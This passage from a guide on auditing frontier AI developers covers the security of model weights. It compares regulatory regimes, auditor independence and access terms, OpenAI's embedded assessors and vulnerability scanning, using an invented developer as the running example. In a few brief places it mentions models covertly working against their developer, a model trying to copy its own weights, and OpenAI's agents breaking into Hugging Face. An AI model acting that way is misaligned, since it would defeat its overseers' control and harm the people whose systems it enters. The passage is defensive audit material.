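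- Anthropic's policy, in the version METR examined, pairs "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards", and its ASL-3 security measures include audits.
- OpenAI's framework distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment and appropriate security controls during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI also promises safeguards against the associated risks during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.
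- Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels" by working out how a model could cause severe harm and what minimum abilities it would need to do so. It has separate levels for misuse, for machine-learning research and for misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

OpenAI's attention to the development stage matters for weight security because a thief can copy a model from the training cluster months before any customer uses it. But these triggers all respond to changes in the model. The invented developer's backup link was a change in the network, so a capability threshold would not have prompted anyone to look at it.

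Early commitments to outside checking were modest. METR's summary describes companies as intending to "explore" accountability mechanisms such as oversight by third parties or boards. It would be hard for an auditor to show that a company had failed to meet such a commitment. A usable commitment would specify who carries out test attacks, on which systems and how often, and who reads the report.

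Even companies that commit to security measures draw on different standards. Mitch and colleagues found a mixture across the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, including the control catalogue of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the accounting profession's SOC 2 and RAND's security levels. If two developers each report that they passed an audit, a reader cannot compare the results without knowing which standard each auditor applied.

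Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026, two months after METR's comparison. An auditor should therefore record which version was in force on the day of the test and which version the company had published when it made the claim.

OpenAI now argues that voluntary commitments are not enough and has called for mandatory national regulation, with common testing, independent assessment and stronger cybersecurity. It has also proposed that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI gives a commercial reason for acting, because it expects AI that speeds up AI research to intensify competition among developers. A company under that pressure would find it easier to pay for security if its rivals had to pay too. A large company can also absorb the cost of an annual audit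 more easily than a small rival.

### Three hypothetical regimes

Mitch and colleagues start from three reasons for regulating security, each of which leads to a different design. If the theft of a model could cause a catastrophe, government should set the rules for every developer of high-risk models. If the main worry is that federal agencies may rely on a model someone has tampered with, regulating the government's suppliers may be enough. If companies neglect security because they expect their rivals to do the same, they could agree on a common standard.

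The names in the table are RAND's. SAFE-AI stands for Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI, and FASSO for the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization. The ratings in the last two rows are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried any of the three.

| | SAFE-AI | SecureAI | FASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All developers, with duties that depend on training compute | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Developers that choose to join |
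| Who tests or audits | Government testers and inspectors | An accredited assessor | An accredited outside auditor |
| Who receives the result | A federal regulator | An expanded FedRAMP office | The consortium, which publishes each member's status |
| Strongest sanction | Fines and a halt to training or deployment | Loss of authorisation | Loss of certification and public disclosure |
| Expected security | High | Medium | Medium-low |
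| Likelihood of compliance | High | Medium | Medium-low |

### SAFE-AI: a regulator with its own testers

SAFE-AI would need an act of Congress. The act would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now evaluates models by voluntary agreement with developers, into a regulator within the Department of Commerce. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would set the compute thresholds. RAND offers these as an illustration:

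- **Tier 1, above 10²⁶ operations.** The developer writes a security plan for withstanding attacks by states. It undergoes regular audits, government penetration tests and continuous reporting.
- **Tier 2, from 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations.** The developer plans how to meet a set of baseline measures and has an audit every year.
- **Tier 3, below 10²³ operations.** The developer registers its models, adopts the baseline measures and certifies its own compliance.

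The baseline could roughly match RAND's SL3, and the outcome-based requirements would be aimed at SL3 and SL4. So even a Tier 1 developer would not have to reach SL5.

Training compute is fairly easy to estimate in advance, but it is a crude boundary between tiers. A common rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. If each parameter takes up two bytes, the invented developer's 1 TB file holds 500 billion of them. Training on 30 trillion tokens would then take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the developer in Tier 2. Training on 35 trillion tokens would take 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations and move the developer up to Tier 1. A thief would get a file of the same size either way, and probably a model of similar ability, but the developer would face government testers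 only in Tier 1. The developer also reports the figure itself, so it has a reason to keep its estimate low if it is close to the line.

Every covered developer would scan its network regularly and send the results to the regulator. It would also report quarterly on minor incidents and on metrics such as how long its security staff take to detect an intrusion. Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and check whether they follow the security plan. At the invented developer, a scan would probably detect the outdated software on the backup server. It would be less likely to reveal that the backup link had no speed limit, but an inspector might quickly learn this by asking an engineer how backups reach the cloud host.

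Teams at the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already test defence contractors without charge, would carry out the penetration tests. They would report to the regulator, which would use the results to recommend changes to the developer's security plan. This arrangement is attractive because the developer neither chooses nor pays the testers, and because NSA staff should know how state attackers work. However, some developers may object to giving an intelligence agency a detailed account of how to break into their systems.

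A developer that failed would receive a corrective action plan with deadlines, such as 90 days for moderate problems and 30 days for critical ones. The developer would discuss its progress with the regulator monthly, and the regulator could adjust the deadlines. Thirty days may be reasonable for replacing network equipment, but it is far too long to leave open a route through which someone could copy out the weights in a little over two hours. For a finding like the backup link, the plan would have to require the developer to close the route at once and allow the 30 days for a permanent repair.

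If the developer still did not fix the problem, the regulator could impose fines. RAND's example fines are $100,000 to $500,000 for each moderate violation, such as a late incident report, and $500,000 to $10 million for repeated failure to install core controls. For systemic failures or wilful negligence, fines would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day. To protect smaller companies, RAND would cap the total at a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent.

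The cap weakens the daily fine considerably. If the invented developer had revenue of $1 billion, its cap would be $20 million, which it would reach after two days of the daily charge. From the third day, further delay would add nothing to its fines. A company with revenue of $20 billion could accumulate daily fines for 78 days before reaching its cap of $400 million. The smaller company would therefore be under much more pressure from the regulator's power to halt training or deployment, which RAND reserves for repeated or severe violations, than from the fine.

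### SecureAI: a condition of selling to government

SecureAI would use the government's buying power to require secure development of AI models. The White House budget office would issue the policy, officials would write it into federal purchasing rules, and an extension of FedRAMP would run the programme. It could start sooner than a scheme that needed a new law because it builds on existing purchasing rules.

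It would also close a gap in the current arrangements. Federal agencies can already use OpenAI and Anthropic models through government-approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues point out that a developer can supply a model this way without applying the full set of security controls to the environment where it builds the model. At the invented developer, the cloud host might protect the agency's copy very well while an intruder altered the original on the training cluster.

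FedRAMP officials would first assign the model a low, moderate or high impact level according to its use and the sensitivity of the data. The developer would then choose an accredited assessor to test its security and submit a security plan. If officials were satisfied, they would grant an authorisation that might last two years. During that time, the developer would run regular vulnerability scans and undergo periodic audits, as well as a reassessment after any major change to the model. A developer that failed to correct a problem could lose the right to take on new federal work, or lose its authorisation.

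The proposed levels would be hard to apply as written. The low level corresponds to SL1 to SL3, the moderate level to SL4 and the high level to SL5. The high level covers models that analyse Secret and Top Secret data, but no developer has yet reached SL5. Officials who followed the table strictly would have to bar every frontier model from that work. If they accepted weaker security instead, a "high" authorisation would not mean that the model had SL5 protection.

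The scheme's coverage would depend on how much developers wanted government business. A company with plenty of private customers could stay out, or apply only for low-impact work. If officials made the requirements too strict, the government might lose access to the best models without making them any safer from theft.

### FASSO: certification by the industry

FASSO would be a consortium of developers and security experts, and government officials would attend but not vote. Membership would be voluntary, but members would agree to accept its findings. A developer would register its model, assess itself and undergo an outside audit. A committee would review the audit and decide whether to certify the developer. A separate panel would hear disputes, and a public registry would show each member's status.

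The main argument for this design is about expertise. The people who run large training clusters may know which controls stop attacks and which only slow down research, and a more difficult control is not always more effective. Companies may also take rules more seriously if they helped write them. Mitch and colleagues worry that government rules could instead encourage box-ticking, and that officials may lack the knowledge to update requirements as threats change.

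The incentives are the weakest of the three. A company that expects to fail can decline to join, and the consortium may soften its standards to attract members. Publishing violations would give certification some force, but the prospect of publicity might deter the companies that most need an audit. Mitch and colleagues point out that NERC and PCI DSS, which are also industry-led, both rely on powers authorised by government. FASSO would have no such backing.

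### Costs and missing standards

SAFE-AI would cost the industry the most, because it covers every high-risk developer and places some duties even on companies far behind the frontier. Experience with defence contractors suggests that small firms would struggle most with the cost. Many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, report that security rules are a serious barrier to winning defence work. They have to pay for assessments, upgrades and training year after year, often without a security team. RAND's tiers would reduce the problem by exempting the smallest developers from outside audits, but would rely on those developers' own statements instead.

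If Congress and the companies rejected all three designs, NSA and CISA teams could still test any developer that asked, without a new regulator or any penalties. Mitch and colleagues expect this to provide the least security, because each company would decide whether to accept a test and what to do about the findings. It might be a useful early step, though, since a developer could discover serious weaknesses without giving a regulator evidence for a fine.

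All three regimes also depend on unfinished technical standards. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 security measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance, including NIST's catalogue and PCI DSS. Several measures had no formal standard, including limits on the rate at which data can leave a system, monitoring of who or what interacts with the weights, and new kinds of hardware protection. An auditor assessing the invented developer under any of these regimes would have no official figure to compare with the developer's limit of 10 megabits per second, so the two sides would have to agree on one before testing began.

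## Choosing the auditor and agreeing scope, criteria and access

Several protections for model weights have no official standard, so an AI developer and its auditor must write many of an audit's terms themselves. They decide who tests which systems, what counts as a pass, what the auditor may see and what it may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees and which leave developers a good deal of influence over timing, scope and publication.

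### Five kinds of auditor and tester

A developer can use its own internal auditors, a commercial testing firm, an accredited assessor, a government team or a non-profit whose staff work temporarily inside the company. The table's entries are broad judgements, and a particular team may do better or worse.

| | Skill | Independence | Access | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Knows the company well; may lack attack specialists | Reports to the board, but the company employs it | Widest, all year round | Small permanent team |
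| Commercial testers | Practised at breaking into systems | The developer chooses and pays them | Whatever the contract allows | Can add staff for a large test |
| Accredited assessors | Good at checking controls against a standard | An outside body can withdraw their accreditation, but the developer usually pays | What the standard requires | Limited by the number of firms that qualify |
| Government red teams | Know how states attack | The developer need not choose or pay them | By law or by invitation | Other government work competes for their time |
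| Embedded non-profit assessors | Know models and AI agents; may know less about networks | Not run for profit, but need the developer's goodwill to get in | Deep, on a few agreed subjects | A handful of people |

Internal auditors report directly to the board, so the managers whose work they examine have less control over what they say. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible subjects of an internal audit into models, the systems around them, and governance. Protecting model weights belongs to the systems group, where auditors are easier to find because ordinary IT and security audit skills carry over well and scarce AI specialists are needed less. Anyone who understands networks could have noticed the invented developer's backup link without knowing how to train a model.

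Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. The executive can see the most sensitive material and decide how much of it each specialist needs. Gomez and colleagues also cite earlier work warning that internal auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. An internal audit is therefore very useful to the board, but gives outsiders weaker evidence.

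Commercial testers are well suited to imitating criminals because they break into systems for a living, but they may be lenient if they want the developer to hire them again. Accredited assessors also have to satisfy the body that accredits them, which gives them a reason to be strict. But California has until 2028 to publish its criteria for recognising AI auditors, so a developer there cannot yet hire one that the state has recognised. Developers do hold general security certificates, such as SOC 2. Gomez and colleagues accept that these support particular technical claims, but found little evidence that outside checks cover company-wide controls or a developer's compliance with its own safety framework.

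Mitch and colleagues make the main case for government teams. They rate SAFE-AI, which relies on these teams, as their strongest regime against attacks by states. They would also give developers more access to government programmes for vetting personnel. Vetting would help against a dishonest employee, whom a network test may miss.

A government audit team would have difficulty finding enough staff and persuading developers to take part. Mitch and colleagues found that regimes short of authority, resources or expertise had more frequent gaps in security, and the health department, with 60 investigators, is an example of a severe staff shortage. A ten-person government team that spent three months on each AI developer could test only four a year, with no time left for retests. Developers may also stay out of a voluntary scheme if its requirements are strict. A government team is therefore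 most valuable for testing claims about security against state attackers, since a commercial firm can usually test claims about security against criminals.

Embedded non-profit assessors know the most about how AI agents behave, but there are few of them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in all. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted in their report have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

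No single kind of auditor covers everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract the work they can't do. The hypothetical developer could have its internal auditors keep a current list of every copy of the weights, and it could hire a commercial firm to try to steal a copy. A separate auditor appointed by the board would then judge the results.

### Protecting the auditor's independence

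The developer usually pays for its own audit, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, using standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the AI industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for an official body that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

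Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in seeing the field grow. But most of these safeguards would restrict the auditors, so that interest is less of a worry than it would be if the paper only asked for more audits.

A developer's control over publication can compromise an auditor even when no fee is at stake. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR helpfully disclosed this at the start of the account, but readers still cannot tell whether OpenAI asked for any changes.

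A developer needs a chance to correct factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues would give it a formal one without letting it influence the conclusions. For example, if the auditor writes that the invented developer's backup link runs at 10 gigabits per second, the developer should be able to show that the correct figure is 1, but not to have a failed criterion reworded as an "opportunity for improvement".

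### Turning a claim into a scope

Suppose the invented developer tells its customers that "our weights are protected against OC3 attackers", meaning criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. Nobody can test this sentence until the two sides have agreed what it covers. "Weights" should include unfinished versions and backups as well as the 1 TB file that customers use. "Protected" could mean that no attacker gets a complete copy, or that the developer notices in time to stop one. The auditor might turn the claim into the following table:

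| Objective | Systems | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals cannot get in from outside | Public API, 400 serving nodes, staff accounts | Testers start from the internet with no credentials | They reach neither the weights nor a key that opens them |
| Control of one serving node does not give access to the weight store | Serving nodes, weight store | Testers start with control of one node | They cannot open the store or reach other nodes |
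| No engineer can copy the weights alone | Training cluster, weight store | Testers start with an ordinary engineer's account | Every copy needs a second person's approval |
| The cloud host's staff cannot copy the weights | Backups and their encryption keys | Testers start with a host administrator's account | They cannot read the backups |
| Nobody can copy the weights quickly or unnoticed | Every route out of these systems, including the backup link | Testers send out a large dummy file | No route exceeds 10 megabits per second; an alert arrives within an hour |
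| Staff stop a theft in progress | Security team, managers, cloud host's emergency contact | Unannounced red-team exercise | Staff close the route within a day |

The one-day limit in the last row comes from the speed limit. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could remove about 11 per cent of the file in a day. If the developer thinks even that much would be valuable, it needs a lower speed limit or a faster response.

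Few developers will pay for the 130 person-weeks that OC3's ten professionals would spend over three months, so most of the tests give the testers a head start, like the leg-ups in Europe's tests of banks. Only the test in the first row measures how hard it is to break in without help.

The contract should also allow "untested" as a result, alongside pass and fail. If the testers run out of time before they examine the serving nodes, the auditor should record those nodes as untested. The written rules of engagement then specify what testers may do to each system.

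### What happens when a system is left out

Suppose the invented developer's lawyers remove the cloud host from the scope because the host's contract forbids testing by outsiders. This removes the fourth row and the backup link in the fifth. The testers could report passes on everything that remained while the host held a complete copy of the weights, at the end of a link with no speed limit or alert. Their report would be accurate, but the developer's claim would still be false, because a thief needs only one copy and can take it from the worst-protected place.

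The host may agree to a limited test, or may have a recent audit of its own that covers the same storage. If the developer encrypts its backups and keeps the keys elsewhere, the auditor can test who can obtain the keys without touching the host's machines. If none of these options is possible, the auditor has to state in the conclusion, not in a footnote, that the claim does not cover the copy at the cloud host.

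Leaving out the training cluster does just as much damage. The developer's researchers might ask for an exemption because a test could interrupt an expensive training run. But this would remove the most important system in the third row. Many engineers have legitimate access to the cluster, so the audit would lose most of its evidence about dishonest employees. Late in training, the cluster's unfinished weights may also be nearly as good as the finished model. Testers could work between runs or on a small replica. Otherwise the developer should make a narrower claim, perhaps that the weights on its serving nodes are protected against outside criminals.

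Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one part of a company and draw a conclusion about the whole. The best precaution is to start the scope from the model weights and list every place that holds a copy or a key to a copy. The auditor should check this list against records that the security team did not write. Supplier invoices work well because a company can forget a backup link but will probably still be paying the cloud host. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their own criteria and change the scope when they find something unexpected. An auditor who discovers a second cloud host in the accounts should be able to examine it without renegotiating the contract.

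### The SL5 Standard as a source of criteria

With a published standard, the auditor and developer don't have to invent every criterion, and it is harder for the developer to pick easy ones. The most ambitious attempt at one for AI is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart and colleagues, which covers SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale. The first draft is dated March 2026 and appeared as a preprint in May.

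The draft is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which means it contains only the additions and changes needed for a special purpose. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, companies that follow it can adopt the additions easily, and readers can quickly see what is new. Auditors can also still use the evidence a developer has already gathered for the ordinary controls. But a developer could follow the whole draft and still fall well short of SL5, because SL5 also requires most of the controls in existing high-security standards. Later versions will include the detailed mapping to those standards.

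The first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Six months is too short to put up a shielded building or to develop a new chip. The draft therefore begins with measures such as these:

- a network with no connection to the outside world
- "weight enclaves", isolated areas for the machines that work directly with the weights, each inside a single building
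- a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which must hold even if other defences fail
- processors that keep the weights encrypted outside the chip and can shut out the computer they are attached to
- deeper vetting and closer monitoring for staff with more sensitive access

Chips show why this order makes sense. According to the draft, the memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell processors still depends on protection in a separate central processor, and chip makers generally do not plan for physical attacks. An AI company that wants better protection has to persuade manufacturers while they are still designing the product. For the next few years, an auditor may therefore find mostly signs of preparation, such as building plans and supplier contracts. These can show that a company is on schedule but do not protect its current weights.

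To see how an auditor would check a single requirement, take the links between buildings. The draft calls for two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one leaves the other's encryption in place. Both must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. If the invented developer wanted to bring its link to the cloud host up to this standard, an auditor might proceed as follows:

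1. List every link between the buildings, and compare the list with the cables in the equipment rooms and the bills from telecoms companies.
2. Check that the model and software version of each device match its certificate.
3. Find out who made the main components. Two brands may contain the same encryption chip, in which case a single flaw could defeat both devices.
4. Have a tester send known data across the link and record the traffic after each device. The data should be unreadable at both points.
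5. Switch off one device at an agreed time. The auditor and developer should decide beforehand whether the link has to stop, or may continue for a while with one layer of encryption.

The third step is the most important, because two devices with the same chip might satisfy the wording of the requirement while defeating its purpose. Even after a clean result, the auditor would still have to examine the cloud host's building, since every site on an SL5 network has to meet all the applicable requirements. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether any number of encryption devices can secure a long-distance link against a state, so an auditor could confirm that the developer meets the requirement without knowing whether the requirement is strong enough.

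The draft is also weak on independence. Under the government rules it borrows for secure buildings, an official authority approves the site, but the draft gives this role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. The draft acknowledges contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and the testing firm Irregular, though it says this does not imply endorsement. Their experience probably makes the requirements more practical, but it would still be unwise to let a company help write the standard, approve its own building and choose the auditor, all without an outside check.

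### Access and the right to publish

An auditor can test a criterion only with the right information. Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors may need into four groups: structural, such as policies and organisation charts; procedural, such as system designs; operational, such as interviews and incident records; and technical, such as logs and code. At the invented developer, the policies and designs might omit the backup link, but the auditor would quickly find it by interviewing the engineer who set it up or checking the network logs.

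Logs and network plans would also help a thief, so developers have good reason to control access. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in a closed environment, or limiting how long they can see the material and how much they can retrieve. Brundage and colleagues would let a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive items on site, under a stricter confidentiality agreement than the rest of the team.

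A pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 used several controls of this kind. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's internal systems and found flaws in them. A Reuters story carried by CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, gives the main terms:

- **Duration:** 21 July to 11 August, about three weeks.
- **Staff:** one researcher from each organisation, accompanied while on site.
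- **Access:** internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff.
- **Devices:** computers issued by OpenAI, which never left the premises.
- **Publication:** a 61-page report for OpenAI and only a broad summary for the public.
- **Redaction:** OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

The rule about devices need not weaken the evidence if the researchers can install the tools they need. It also addresses AI companies' worry, reported by Reuters, that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. An escort weakens the evidence more, because an engineer may be less frank about a shortcut with a colleague in the room. The two researchers also had only three weeks. That is about six person-weeks, enough to examine a few systems closely but far too little to cover the invented developer's six-row table.

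The redaction rule harms public readers most, because they cannot know whether a missing detail was trivial or the reason for the researchers' concern. METR and Redwood had been able to disclose redactions in some earlier evaluations, and said they expected more openness in future ones. A better contract would let the auditor say where the developer removed material and how the removal affects the conclusions. The full report should also go to people who do not run the audited systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest the board and, in some cases, a regulator.

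Security findings need some delay before publication, because describing an unfixed route to the model weights would help thieves. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the assessors publish. This is reasonable if the contract sets a publication date. Without one, a developer could keep a finding secret by leaving the problem unfixed.

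### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations to begin this work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors will see some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

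*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, describes the four remits at length. The last column of the table compares each with the subject of a security audit.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Nearest point to infrastructure security |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Monitoring of models in internal use |
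| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | None |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it; perhaps later a broader test of monitoring | Monitoring of AI agents |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | None |

The terms differ widely. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or about 100 person-weeks if all of them work full time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site pilot. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with about eight weeks of work with broader access in early 2027.

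Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Information from employees is more restricted. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

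Goodfire's position is the least like an auditor's. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. The blog post cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it counts more as help for the developer than as an independent check.

Critics objected mainly that this was much less than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has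 to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would seriously handicap a security audit, because the person who knows about a forgotten link may be someone no manager thought to list.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators until the company fired him, called Altman's promise an overstatement that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but he knows better than most how much access the earlier evaluators had.

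OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but it does not explain why the terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive had offered two months earlier, without waiting for standards.

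None of the four remits covers infrastructure security. Apollo and METR may learn whether OpenAI would notice one of its own models misbehaving, which matters for security because a model could try to copy its own weights. But no assessor is asked to find out whether a criminal group or a bribed engineer could copy the weights. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already described third-party assessments as evaluations of models, so the gap is not new. If the invented developer hired the same four organisations on the same terms, all of them could do their work well without looking at the backup link.

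A developer in that position would still need a separate security tester, and should examine the tester's own safeguards before giving it access. ITPro names Irregular as the source of misconfigurations that led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

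## Vulnerability assessment

Once the developer and the auditor have agreed on terms, the tester usually begins with a vulnerability assessment. This costs much less than trying to break in, and it helps the tester decide where to try. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) set out NIST's general method in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. They warn that no single technique gives a full picture, so assessors should test the systems, review records and settings, and interview staff.

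NIST also publishes procedures for checking individual security controls, in Pillitteri's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2022), known as SP 800-53A. One of these controls covers vulnerability scanning. According to ATO Pathways' *RA-5*, it requires an organisation to define how often it scans, how quickly it repairs real vulnerabilities and who receives the results. At the invented developer, the assessor would read these figures in the security policy, ask engineers whether they follow them, and look up the dates of past scans. If the policy calls for monthly scans and the logs contain none between March and June, the control is not working, even though the policy exists.

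### Listing the machines

A scanner can examine only the machines it can reach, so the assessment starts with an inventory. Active discovery sends traffic to a range of addresses and records the replies. It is quick but misses machines that are switched off or sit behind a firewall. Passive discovery monitors network traffic and can show which machines communicate with each other, but it takes longer and misses any machine that sends no traffic. Testers can fill some of the gaps by checking existing asset lists and walking through the building.

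Suppose the example developer's records list 400 serving nodes, but active discovery finds only 391. The other nine may be under repair, or a firewall may be blocking the scanner. Passive discovery then picks up a machine that is not in the records and sends a lot of data to the cloud host every Sunday. It is the backup server, which the engineers who set it up never added to the records.

*RA-5 Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning* reproduces NIST guidance that lets organisations express coverage as a percentage of components or by how critical the systems are. For an AI developer, the percentage can be very misleading, because an assessment that covered 99 per cent of 1,000 machines could have left out all ten that store the weights. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 RA-5* includes NIST's warning against overlooking routers, switches, printers and copiers. An AI developer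 should add to this list the small management computers built into most servers, which can restart or reinstall a server even when its main system is off.

### Scanning with and without a login

A vulnerability scanner identifies the software on each machine and compares it with a database of known weaknesses. Without a login, it relies on what the machine reveals over the network, such as a version number that an administrator may have disguised. With an administrator's login, it can read the installed software, missing updates and settings directly.

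A scan from the internet would not reach the invented developer's backup server. A scan from inside the network without a login might find one open port and yield a guess at the program behind it. Only a scan with a login would reliably list the server's outdated software. The external scan is still worth running because it shows roughly what an outsider would see.

Scanning has its own risks. An account that can read the settings of all 400 serving nodes would be very useful to a thief, so the developer should create it for the scan and delete it afterwards. Scans can also slow a network, and many scanners include tests designed to overload a machine. The tester can turn these tests off, which is wise on a training cluster during an expensive run.

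### Settings, access rights and suppliers

Scanners miss some serious weaknesses, such as the missing speed limit on the backup link, because they involve no faulty software and have no entry in the scanner's database. To find them, the tester has to read the network rules and compare them with the developer's claims. The tester also reviews access rights by listing every account that can read the weight store, including those that programs use, and asking why each one needs access. The list might include the accounts of several engineers who moved to other teams last year, and that of a backup service whose key sits in a file on the backup server.

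The tester also needs a list of the outside components in each system, including the inference software that runs the model, which has its own kinds of flaws. Without this list, the developer can't tell whether a newly announced flaw affects its systems. The tester should find out how suppliers deliver updates and which of their staff can log in to those systems.

JFrog Artifactory is a program that companies use to store and distribute software packages. SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* reports that in August 2026 CISA added an Artifactory flaw to a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw let logged-in users write data outside the directories meant for them. A company that supplied all its servers from one Artifactory store would have to update the program and check that nobody had altered a package.

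### Confirming the findings

Scanners often report weaknesses that do not exist. For example, a supplier may repair a flaw without changing the program's version number, so the scanner still flags it. The tester has to check the installed files or settings, usually without exploiting the weakness. The results can be compared with those of a second scanner, but the two may rate risk on different scales, so Scarfone and colleagues tell assessors to set the risk levels themselves.

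The number of findings can also be misleading. If all 400 serving nodes load the same disk image, one outdated program in that image produces 400 findings. A drop from 450 findings to 50 might therefore look like the result of a year's work when an engineer only spent an afternoon updating the image.

### Deciding what to repair first

Security teams commonly rank findings with three public measures:

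- **The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)** rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score is higher if an attacker can use the flaw over a network, without a login or a user's help, and could do a lot of damage. It does not estimate how likely an attack is.
- **The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)** estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The attack could happen anywhere, so a figure of 60 per cent is not one company's chance of being a victim.
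- **CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue** lists flaws that attackers have already used.

The table applies them to three invented findings.

| Location of the flaw | CVSS | EPSS | In CISA's catalogue | Route to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test server on an isolated network | 9.8 | 2% | No | None |
| Public careers website | 7.5 | 60% | Yes | None |
| Backup server | 5.5 | 0.5% | No | Holds a key that opens the weight store |

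The developer would repair the test server first if it went by severity, and the website first if it went by EPSS or the catalogue. The backup server ranks last on severity and likelihood and is not in the catalogue, but the developer should repair it first because of the key. The website should come next, since attackers are already using its flaw elsewhere, and the test server can wait. The developer should move the key the same day, even if the software update takes longer.

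The scores describe the flaw correctly, but they do not account for the developer's network. A company can adjust a CVSS score for its own systems, but the published number does not include that adjustment. The misplaced key has no EPSS estimate and cannot appear in the catalogue, because both cover only published software flaws.

EPSS and the catalogue are also more informative about criminals than about states, because they depend on attacks that somebody noticed. If one of RAND's OC4 attackers quietly used a flaw once against a single AI company, the attack might never be recorded. A low EPSS score is therefore some reassurance about opportunistic attackers but very little about states.

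Several minor flaws can also combine into a serious one. Scanners cannot reliably detect such combinations, so auditors use penetration tests to chain weaknesses together.

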